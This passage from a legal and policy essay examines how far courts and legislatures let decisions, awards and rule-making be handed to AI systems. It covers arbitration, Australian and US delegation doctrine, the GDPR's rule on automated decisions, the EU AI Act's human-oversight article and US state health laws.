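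On the narrower reading, the arbitrator went wrong by relying on AI without checking it. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* stresses that the court required only that arbitrators remain personally responsible for their reasoning and authorities, and did not reject AI in arbitration. Wolters Kluwer's article adds that the award would have stood if the arbitrator had verified his sources. Sookman (2026) takes a middle position, that an arbitrator breaches the rule when a language model effectively decides the case and writes the reasons, but not when it serves only as a tool.

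Parts of the judgment support the strict reading. Justice Sheehan wrote that the chosen arbitrator should draft the decision without delegating the drafting to third parties. He also cited Canadian Judicial Council guidelines, which he described as forbidding judges to delegate the drafting of decisions to AI. But the passage he quoted forbids judges to delegate their power to decide, and doesn't mention drafting. He also wrote that awards with wrong citations, or awards drafted with AI as a tool, will not always have the same outcome, which is hard to reconcile with a complete ban on AI drafting.

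The narrower reading fits what the Quebec Superior Court decided, but Wolters Kluwer's article goes too far in claiming that genuine sources would have saved the award. Justice Sheehan's examples of awards that might survive involve limited AI use or a less important issue. He did not consider an arbitrator who gives the whole file to an AI system, receives a finished award and confirms that every citation is real. That arbitrator has skipped the writing that might have changed his mind, and the parties have received reasoning he did not work out. Most of Justice Sheehan's reasons for the rule apply to this arbitrator too.

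An arbitrator who delegates to a system that cites real cases correctly would be difficult to catch, because the invented authorities were the only evidence of delegation in this case. Parties who care about this may need to require arbitrators to disclose how they use AI, and Arbitration Matters suggests that parties consider such a requirement when they write arbitration clauses.

Parties may also agree to have a machine decide. Arbitration Matters reports that the American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitrator for two-party, documents-only construction disputes below a certain value. This is consistent with the Quebec ruling, because the rule protects the parties' choice of decision-maker and they can choose software. A benefits claimant never chose who would decide her case, so only the legislature could allow a machine to decide it.

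### A letter without a decision behind it

A legal requirement that a human make the decision doesn't always help the citizen. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a man who had filed four years of tax returns late. He owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest.

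An official discussed the request with Mr Pintarich, then typed some details into a computer template. The system produced a letter, which went out on 8 December 2014 without the official reading it. The tax office agreed in the letter to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Mr Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow money from a bank, and paid on time. The official later said that he had never decided to cancel any interest and could not explain how that sentence got into the letter. In 2016 the tax office cancelled only a small part of the interest.

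Mr Pintarich argued that the office had already made its decision in 2014 and could not make another. All three appeal judges thought that the letter, read naturally, meant he would owe nothing more once he had paid, but he lost two to one. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, the majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. No official had reached the conclusion stated in the letter.

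Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He thought a court should ask whether the official was following the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. He reasoned that if the official had dictated a letter and signed a faulty typed version without reading it, the tax office could not have disowned it, and he saw no reason to treat a template differently. He also worried about the bank, which had relied on the letter to lend money. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare. Justice Kerr doubted this because officials were coming to rely so much on automation.

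The Quebec and Australian judges both looked for human thought behind a document and found none. This let Osman escape an award against it in Quebec, and let the government in Australia escape a promise that a citizen had relied on. Under the majority's rule, an agency could automate its letters, enforce the ones that suit it and disown the rest because nobody had thought about them. Justice Kerr's approach prevents this by holding the agency to what it sends out. A court could still set the decision aside as unlawful, so his approach does not allow a machine to exercise every power, but the citizen would at least have a decision to rely on or challenge.

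### Statutes that treat an output as a decision

Legislatures can avoid the problem by passing a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of an official or agency. Justice Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 contains another, for benefit decisions.

Such a provision satisfies the second step of the test, because the statute permits the arrangement. It also removes the need to find a mental process or to extend the Carltona principle to software. If a deeming provision had covered the tax office's letters, Mr Pintarich would have had a much stronger case, because his letter would have counted as the office's decision whatever the official was thinking.

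But a deeming provision settles only whose decision it is. It doesn't make a wrong calculation right, and a provision for registering business names would not authorise software to cancel tax debts. If a legislature passed a deeming provision for hardship requests, the benefits office could lawfully automate those decisions, and anyone who still objected would need a reason other than the rule against sub-delegation. The rule protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker, so it gives the legislature no reason to choose a human.

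### Directors and judges

Company directors may delegate far more than an arbitrator may. In Britain, they must exercise independent judgement and reasonable care under the Companies Act 2006, but they can leave most of a company's decisions to its managers. Barings bank collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid enormous losses. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified directors who had failed to supervise the business properly. The judge held that directors may delegate functions and trust competent people to a reasonable extent, but must keep supervising them and know enough about the business to do so.

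Some matters need a director's own attention. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of Centro, an Australian property group, had approved accounts that listed more than a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the outside auditors had missed the error. The Federal Court held that the directors should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice it themselves. A board could therefore let an AI system choose suppliers or prepare the accounts, if it supervised the system with reasonable care. The directors would still have to read the accounts before approving them, even if the system makes fewer mistakes than they do.

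Judges have less freedom to delegate. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, they may not delegate their decision-making power to an assistant or a computer program, whatever its capabilities, so the ban will not lapse as programs improve.

Telling judges and arbitrators which kinds of help they may accept is harder. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators advises arbitrators not to delegate legal research or analysis to AI "if such use could influence procedural or substantive decisions". Read literally, this rules out using AI for nearly all legal research, since research that could not influence a decision has little point. The advice is also stricter than the Quebec judgment, in which Justice Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool.

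In *Using AI for Legal Tasks*, Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, offers a more workable test. He argues that people over-delegate when they let AI output replace their own judgement before they have done the work needed to understand, test and take responsibility for it. He thinks checking a finished draft is not enough, because a persuasive summary can stop a judge from considering the case from another angle. He recommends deciding in advance "what may be assisted and what must be owned". For example, a judge might ask AI to organise the two sides' submissions, but would find the facts, apply the law and explain the ruling herself. The article carries a note that generative AI assisted with it.

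## How far a legislature may hand over lawmaking

A statute can lift the rule against sub-delegation, so a legislature might let software write the eligibility rules. But the US Constitution limits how much of its power Congress may give away, and judges have been trying to work out where that limit lies for two centuries.

### Laws but not legislators

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic reason for such a limit in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). On his account, political power begins with the people, who set up a legislature and agree to obey only the lawmakers they chose. They grant it the power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators", so it can't transfer lawmaking to anyone else.

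Locke's argument applies however good the substitute is, because even a wiser lawmaker would be one the people had not chosen. But Locke did not explain how much a law can leave open before the officials who carry it out become lawmakers themselves. Suppose a legislature tells a benefits office to support "households in need" and leaves it to define "households" and "need". The legislature has passed a law, but the office will make most of the choices that matter to claimants.

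Judges inferred the nondelegation doctrine from Article I of the US Constitution, which gives "all legislative Powers herein granted" to Congress but doesn't mention delegation. In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished powers that are "strictly and exclusively legislative" from less important matters, on which Congress may let others "fill up the details". He admitted that nobody had drawn the line exactly. Eskridge and Rao point out in *Article I, Section 1* that throughout the nineteenth century the Supreme Court assumed the doctrine existed but never struck down a law under it.

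### The intelligible principle

The modern test comes from *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had set import duties and told the President to adjust them where they failed to equalise production costs at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. Chief Justice Taft, writing for a unanimous Court, held that Congress may grant such a power if it lays down an "intelligible principle" that the recipient must follow. The principle here was to equalise costs, so Coolidge's task was mostly investigation and arithmetic.

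Seven years later the Court struck down two grants of power, both in the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central part of President Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The first, at issue in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas. Eight of the nine justices held that Congress had not told him when to impose the ban or what policy it should serve.

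*A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) concerned the President's much larger power to approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups had drafted for their own industries. Breaking a code was a crime, and a jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, who sold poultry in Brooklyn, under the local poultry code. The Court unanimously overturned the convictions because Congress had not defined fair competition and the codes could cover almost any business. Justice Cardozo, the only dissenter in the oil case, agreed this time and called the arrangement "delegation running riot".

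The Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since. It has accepted instructions as loose as to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". In *Mistretta v. United States* (1989), it voted eight to one to uphold the power of a new Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that bound federal judges. Congress had given the commission a list of goals and factors to consider.

Justice Scalia dissented, although he thought the guidance was adequate. He reasoned that every statute leaves some policy judgements to the people who carry it out, so disputes about vague statutes are "not over a point of principle but over a question of degree", which judges are poorly placed to settle. He objected because the commission did nothing except make rules. He thought officials may make rules while enforcing a law, but he called a body with no other job "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". No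 other justice joined him. His distinction would count against setting up an AI system solely to issue rules, but much less against an agency that used one to help draft the rules it enforces.

### Gorsuch's alternative

A stricter test nearly won a majority in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). A 2006 statute required sex offenders to register and let the Attorney General decide how the requirement applied to people convicted before it passed. Four justices read the statute as requiring him to register those people as soon as feasible, and considered that enough guidance. Justice Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold the law but said he was willing to reconsider the doctrine.

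Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented. He argued that Congress may set a policy and let others fill in the details, make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds, or give the other branches non-legislative work, such as some foreign affairs matters in which the President has his own powers. On this test, Congress could raise benefits whenever inflation passes 5% and leave an agency to measure inflation, but it could not have the agency decide which claimants deserve support.

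This would rule out many statutes that the current test allows, but it doesn't remove the question of degree. Judges might disagree, for example, about whether a limit on claimants' savings is a detail of a policy of helping the poor or the policy itself.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a student comment in the Harvard Law Review, says that *Gundy* raised hopes of a revival of the non-delegation doctrine. The Supreme Court's decision in the case it discusses disappointed those hopes. American phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the share of certain revenues that they pay, and for early 2022 it chose 25.2%. Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, asked the FCC to set the rate at 0% and then sued.

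In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's subsidy scheme by six to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and must give more guidance when that power is broader. The statute required contributions to be "sufficient" to fund the subsidies, which she read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. The FCC could subsidise only services that were essential, affordable and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers. The challengers wanted Congress to set a numerical limit. Kagan replied that a cap of $5 trillion would satisfy their rule without restraining anybody, while tight limits expressed in words would fail it.

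Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, thought the scheme failed even the lenient test. The rate had risen from under 4% in 1998 to nearly 37% without any change to the statute, though he conceded that this was partly because the revenues it applied to had shrunk. He also defended even an absurdly high cap, because members of Congress who voted for a $5 trillion limit would have to explain it to their constituents, while now they can blame the FCC.

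The Court has since declined another chance to change the test. It refused to hear a refrigerants company's challenge to a 2020 statute on hydrofluorocarbons, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law*.

### Private bodies that only advise

The challengers also complained that the FCC had given power to a private company, a non-profit corporation owned by an association of phone companies. The corporation estimates the fund's costs and adds up the phone companies' expected revenues, and the FCC uses both figures to set the rate.

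The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private body unsupervised public power. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the rule to two coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let large producers and mine workers agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller competitors. It called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" but rested the decision on the competitors' right to due process. That is why most counts of statutes struck down under the nondelegation doctrine stop at 1935. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them.

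Consumers' Research said that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Supreme Court replied that how often the FCC revised them did not matter, because a private recommendation is lawful if it can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given" that approval is. Kagan added that a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. Former commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before submitting them. The company's job is also narrow, which leaves less to disagree about.

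Justice Jackson joined the opinion but doubted that a separate private doctrine exists, because she found nothing in the Constitution's text to support one. Lower courts that apply the doctrine disagree about how much supervision is enough. A private authority proposes and enforces rules for American horseracing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional because it can investigate, fine and sue without the FTC's permission, and its penalties normally take effect before any review. The Sixth Circuit upheld those powers against a general challenge, partly because the FTC could write rules requiring the authority to get permission first. According to the Congressional Research Service, petitions to the Supreme Court were pending in September 2026.

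### An official who approves every draft

Suppose a federal benefits agency has an AI system draft its eligibility rules, and a senior official signs each draft unchanged. If judges treated the system like a private adviser, the official's signature would probably satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine. English law is stricter with ministers who rubber-stamp advice.

The justices' conclusion fits such a system better than their reasons do. The FCC's company may not make policy and must ask for guidance when a rule is unclear. If the FCC seldom corrects the company's sums, it may be because they are correct. But deciding who counts as a member of a household is policy, and an official who has approved 300 such drafts without a change has probably stopped reading them closely. A later court could limit *Consumers' Research* to narrow assignments for this reason, although Kagan's wording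 is broader.

The case offers less support for an arrangement with a human on the loop. The challengers also attacked the rule that makes the FCC's rate final if the commission does nothing for 14 days. Kagan answered that the FCC had already reviewed the figures and published the rate before the 14 days began. An agency could not say the same if its officials first looked at a rule after it took effect. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning might still help the agency if its officials had the power to require prior approval and chose not to.

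If the official's approval did not count, it would also be unclear who could lawfully hold the power. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that when Congress gives government power to a private entity, the entity's directors need the same kind of appointment as federal officers. By default, the President nominates such officers and the Senate confirms them, and it is hard to see how a computer program could go through either step. An agency therefore has good reason to insist that its official made the rule.

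In his separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*, Justice Kavanaugh accepted broad delegations largely because voters can hold the President responsible for what agencies do. He worried about independent agencies, whose heads the President could not dismiss at will, and suggested either ending that protection or applying a stricter nondelegation rule to those agencies. Somin (2026) reported in *Can Trump v. Slaughter be Used to Challenge the Continued Legality* that in June 2026 the Court ruled against laws that protect such officials. But the power to dismiss the official who signs the rules gives the President little control over them if that official doesn't understand how the AI system produced them.

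### Whether machine learning satisfies the doctrine

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) is the best-known defence of automated rule-making. It describes traffic signals in Los Angeles, where a machine-learning system decides when each light turns red and so sets the rule for drivers at that moment. A more ambitious system might choose a workplace safety regulation. Officials would write several possible regulations and define a goal mathematically, as an objective function. The program would simulate how employers might respond to each regulation, then select the one that scored best.

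Coglianese and Lehr argued that such a system would easily satisfy the intelligible-principle test, because if "the public interest" is clear enough, so is any goal precise enough for a computer to maximise. They also thought the private non-delegation doctrine posed little difficulty, because software has no business interests of its own and officials choose its goal and can reject its output or "pull the plug". They compared the software to a thermometer that food regulators use when deciding how cold to keep fish. In an earlier case, a court had let the FCC rely on a private firm's measurements of radio audiences because the FCC still decided which station mergers served the public interest.

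Coglianese and Lehr's argument about precision has a gap, because the intelligible principle has to come from Congress. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't make an invalid delegation valid by adopting limits of its own. An objective function written by an agency's engineers therefore can't supply a principle that the statute lacks. They assumed that Congress would set the goal when it authorised machine learning, but an agency may well use AI under an older statute. Kagan's $5 trillion example also shows that a number can be precise and still give no useful guidance.

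The thermometer comparison works for measurement but not for choosing a rule. Someone who knows how warm the fish is must still decide how many cases of food poisoning are acceptable in return for cheaper fish. In the safety example, officials make that choice when they write the objective function, so the comparison holds only if they write it carefully and the program has no other discretion. The software's lack of self-interest doesn't settle the matter either, because the company that supplies it may have a strong interest in the rules. For example, an agency might use a developer's model to draft rules for AI developers.

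In 2017 they also assumed that algorithms could not write regulations from scratch, so people would always supply the options. A language model can now draft a whole rule from a one-line request, without officials specifying either the options or an objective function. This greatly weakens the defence that people have already made the important choices. Their conclusion about the intelligible principle may still hold, because judges look for that principle in the statute, and a phrase clear enough to guide a human agency doesn't become less clear when the agency uses software.

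Bell (2021) raised objections that don't depend on delegation. Administrative law requires agencies to judge people by announced criteria, connect their rules rationally to a purpose, and open their decisions to outside review. Bell thought AI threatened all three because it is opaque and relies on correlations that make no intuitive sense. An agency may lose in court because it can't explain why its system chose a rule, even if Congress was entitled to delegate the power. Bell expected these problems to constrain agencies "at least for now", and they would matter less if a system could give reasons that officials could check.

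### The dispute over the founding

Supporters of a strict rule say that the Constitution's framers intended one. Judge Neomi Rao points to the framers' belief that a large elected assembly would protect liberty better than officials acting alone. Congress has to deliberate and win majorities in two chambers, but delegation lets an agency make law without doing either. Tax statutes offer some evidence of early practice. Gorsuch noted in his *Consumers' Research* dissent that Congress set the 1791 tax on spirits to the penny. Gordon writes in *Nondelegation* that the Supreme Court at least purported to take the doctrine seriously before the New Deal.

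On the other side, Eskridge thinks the text is ambiguous. Giving Congress all legislative power might mean that nobody else may make binding rules, or that Congress is supreme and can authorise others to make them. He finds very little historical support for the stricter reading. The legal scholars Julian Davis Mortenson and Nicholas Bagley went further in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021). They argued that Locke and the founders objected to a legislature permanently giving up its power, which is different from lending it to officials and keeping the right to take it back.

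Early statutes are also evidence for this view, and Kavanaugh listed several in *Consumers' Research*. In 1789 Congress provided for military pensions under whatever regulations the President might direct, and in 1794 it let him impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required them. A 1798 law let federal commissioners revise property valuations as seemed "just and equitable". Gorsuch replied that pensions were not a traditionally legislative matter, that embargoes involved foreign affairs, and that Congress had capped the 1798 tax at $2 million and divided it among the states.

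His replies explain each example, but they also show that even the strict side's rule has large exceptions with uncertain boundaries. Thomas has since argued, in a dissent that Oyez summarises, that the doctrine doesn't apply to foreign commerce, so Congress may freely delegate the power to set tariffs, though the intelligible principle test comes from a tariff case. The early record fits a rule against giving away lawmaking as a whole better than it fits a detailed rule about how specific each statute must be.

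### Why judges so rarely enforce it

Locke's argument gives the doctrine a principled basis, even though the Court has struck down delegations only twice in more than two centuries. Officials may carry out choices that elected lawmakers have made, but may not make those choices for them. No member of the Court defends handing over all lawmaking power. Even Scalia, who was reluctant to enforce the line, wrote that Congress could not "vote all power to the President and adjourn" for good.

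A limit can be principled even when applying it requires judgments of degree. Judges decide every day whether a driver took reasonable care, and close cases don't make negligence law empty. But a ruling that a delegation is excessive has wider consequences than an order for a careless driver to pay someone, because it may shut down a national programme that an elected Congress created. Kagan warned in *Gundy* that if the statute in that case was invalid, most of government would be too.

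One gentler tool judges have is the major questions doctrine, under which they assume that Congress has not given an agency a decision of great economic or political importance unless it clearly said so. Kavanaugh thinks this addresses many of the concerns about broad delegation. Gorsuch objects that it is useless when Congress expressly delegates its power, and Eskridge complains that the Court has applied it more strictly to the Biden administration than to Trump's. A statute that expressly let an AI system write national tax rules would avoid the doctrine, so judges would have to decide whether the delegation itself was constitutional.

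Supporters of stricter enforcement think the fear that it would cause chaos is exaggerated. Bull (2025) argues in *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* that Congress often gives agencies clear directions already and could meet a higher standard. Bull wrote the report for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limits on government. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* adds that none of the Court's precedents prevents it from striking down a statute in future. Both points are fair, but they show only that judges could enforce limits on delegation, and a legislature deciding what to automate can't expect them to.

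The record is better evidence that the test is weak than that the reason for limiting delegation is bad. A test that accepts "the public interest" as guidance will block almost nothing short of a complete surrender of lawmaking power. Judges also usually consider one scheme at a time. In *Consumers' Research*, the lower court had struck down the phone fund because Congress's grant of power to the FCC was combined with the FCC's reliance on a private company. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning, holding that two lawful arrangements under different doctrines don't add up to an unlawful one. It accepted that restrictions of the same kind can accumulate, as when two layers of job protection left the President unable to control an official. But the Court has never struck down a grant of rule-making power because of how many others Congress had already made.

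Congress could therefore authorise AI systems to draft rules on benefits, then on medicines, then on banking. If each statute included a sentence of guidance and required an official to sign the rules, courts would probably uphold it. Congress could repeal the statutes later, but Rao points out that withdrawing a power requires new legislation, which is hard to pass. She also thinks members of Congress delegate partly to avoid responsibility for difficult choices. If she is right, they have a reason to keep delegating to AI systems even when voters would rather they didn't.

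## When the law requires a human in decisions about people

Since the 1970s, several legislatures have also required a person to take part in certain decisions about individuals, such as whether to lend them money or pay for their medical treatment. Some of these laws forbid machines from making the decision, some let the person affected ask for a human afterwards, and others regulate only how companies design and run the system. The hypothetical benefits office has to work out which of its functions each law covers, what the human must do, who can waive the requirement and what the consequences of a breach would be.

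### France, 1978

Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces the idea of legally requiring a human in these decisions to a French scandal over SAFARI, a government database. The press had revealed a plan to combine the state's data on each citizen under a single identifier. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, the data law that followed in 1978 was the first to contain a right to a human decision.

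Under Article 2 of the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court that has to assess a person's behaviour may not base its decision on a computer-generated profile of that person's personality. Public authorities and private companies may consider such a profile, but it can't be the only basis for their decision. The article has no exceptions, so a bank could not rely on a profile alone, even with the customer's consent. Article 3 adds a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind an automated result.

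These rules apply only to judgements of human behaviour. They would not affect function 2 at the benefits office, because the weekly amount depends on facts such as income and rent. But they would stop an officer from refusing a hardship payment solely because a program had classed the claimant as irresponsible with money.

Djeffal describes the reasons given in the parliamentary report on the bill. Legislators had heard about "crime coefficients" in the United States and feared that decisions would lose their "humane character", although they admitted that human decisions could be "fallible". They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where someone had to interpret the law. A more accurate computer would not remove the worry about responsibility, which is stronger for hardship requests and appeals, which require interpretation, than for adding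 up a family's income. But the rule for officials does little to address this worry, since an official with a profile and one other document can blame the computer almost as easily as an official with only the profile.

Forty years later, French legislators were still treating courts more strictly than other decision-makers. *Amendement n° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) proposed barring judges from basing decisions on automated personality assessments, and everyone else from relying on automated profiling alone. A National Assembly committee adopted it.

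### Article 22 and the credit score

A 1995 directive required every EU member state to adopt a rule on automated decisions. Djeffal quotes the European Commission's worry that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so officials may give it too much weight. The current rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

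The leading judgment on Article 22 of the GDPR is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision about someone, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on that person or affect them to a similar degree. The GDPR's own example of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

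A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
2. EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide the same safeguards. In an EU country, a provision that merely deemed a computer's output to be an official's decision would therefore not be enough.

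Humans can have two different roles under Article 22. If an official plays a real part before the decision is made, the decision isn't "solely" automated and the article doesn't apply. European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidelines that this official must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the result. Lord Sales later suggested almost the same test for officials who use AI. If one of the article's exceptions applies, the decision may be fully automated, and a human reviews it only if the person affected asks.

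The benefits office can rarely rely on consent, because claimants who need the money can hardly refuse. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent to a public authority is also unlikely to be freely given. The office would therefore need a statute before it could automate even function 2.

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court called OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the CJEU.

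The CJEU held that the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its method to OQ under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank usually could not explain it because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The court also settled a dispute about the word "right" in Article 22 by reading the article as a prohibition, which organisations must obey even if nobody complains.

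In SCHUFA, a number counted as a decision although no person at the agency had considered OQ's case, whereas Mr Pintarich's letter from the Australian tax office didn't count as one because no official had reached the conclusion in it. The European approach is much harder to evade. If the benefits office bought fraud scores from a company and refused nearly everyone who scored badly, the score would need to fall within one of the exceptions, even though an officer signed each refusal. The judgment doesn't settle how heavily the office must rely on the score, and an office that overruled a third of the bad scores would have an arguable defence.

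### Britain reverses the default

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. The government presented the Act as a way to make responsible automation easier.

Under the new articles, organisations may generally make significant decisions without human involvement. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old prohibition still applies mainly to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. These decisions need either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement",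 and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

For most decisions, a human now gets involved only if the person affected asks, so a claimant who is refused, feels ashamed and gives up will never reach one.

The remaining prohibition could be awkward to apply to hardship requests. British data law might let software decide an ordinary request about a broken boiler. But if a pensioner writes that she has pneumonia and the software takes this into account, its decision is based partly on health data, so the stricter rule applies. The office can't know which letters mention an illness until it has read them, so it would be safer to have an officer decide all hardship requests or to get a statute that covers them. It would probably need the statute anyway, because of the rule against sub-delegation.

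### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems rather than individual decisions. Its strictest general rules apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits, scoring credit, hiring and sorting emergency patients. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rules on human oversight in five paragraphs:

1. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
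2. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.
4. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override the output or bring the system to a safe stop. The paragraph adds that they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.
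5. An organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a watch list, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Only the fifth paragraph requires anyone to approve an output before it takes effect, and it has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Governments are especially likely to use face recognition in these fields.

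The rest of Article 14 is compatible with a human on the loop. A benefits system could refuse hundreds of claims a day without anyone reviewing them individually, as long as an official could monitor and overrule it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the refusals, but a claimant can't use Article 14 to insist that the official look at her case.

The duty concerning automation bias is also modest. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the article sets no standard for how often they must catch a wrong output. Whether this awareness makes people better reviewers is an empirical question.

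The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *The accountability vacuum*, an opinion article about AI agents, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that many required reviews fall well short of this and give organisations a legal defence while the reviewer takes the blame. They think reviewers need to know why the system proposes an action, what data it used and whether the action is reversible. They think reviewers also need enough time and a power to refuse that the system cannot bypass. Article 14 covers some of this, particularly the power to override, but doesn't mention time. An official with 40 seconds per case might satisfy its wording, although a regulator could argue that she lacked the "necessary support" under Article 26.

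### When the European rules start

The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems described above do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The reason given in its preamble is delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 11 changes to the Act, none of which alters the text of Article 14.

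A high-risk system already in use when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An EU benefits office that introduced an eligibility system in early 2027 and didn't significantly change its design could run it for more than three years before Article 14 applied.

The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit how Article 14 applies to products where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify when, so companies that make AI for medical devices know when the rules begin but not exactly which ones they will have to follow. Article 22 of the GDPR applies throughout this period, so it is the EU benefits office's main concern for now.

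### American laws on treatment and therapy

In the United States, some of the strictest requirements are in state health law. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

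Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The requirement covers denials, so an insurer can still automate approvals.

It makes sense to treat approvals and refusals differently. The insurer pays for wrong approvals, so it has a reason to avoid them. Wrong refusals save it money, at least until patients appeal, and software lowers the cost of refusing. A doctor who signs refusals without reading them may have to answer to a licensing board and could lose their licence, a risk a program doesn't face. This reason for requiring a doctor would remain even if the program became very accurate, because the insurer could still choose how strict to make it. California's concern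 with individual circumstances is now a weaker reason to require a human, since a language model can read a patient's notes.

In August 2025, Illinois reserved therapy services for licensed professionals with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Therapists may use AI for work such as scheduling and keeping records, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. They must also review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Clients can't waive these limits by agreeing to an AI therapist. The Act exempts religious counselling and peer support, so people may still turn to an unlicensed pastor or friend.

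The law's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. This is a reason to require qualifications, and a reason to exclude machines only as long as no machine has them. The exemption for pastors suggests that legislators also wanted to respect people's choice of whom to confide in, but they didn't extend it to people who prefer to confide in a chatbot.

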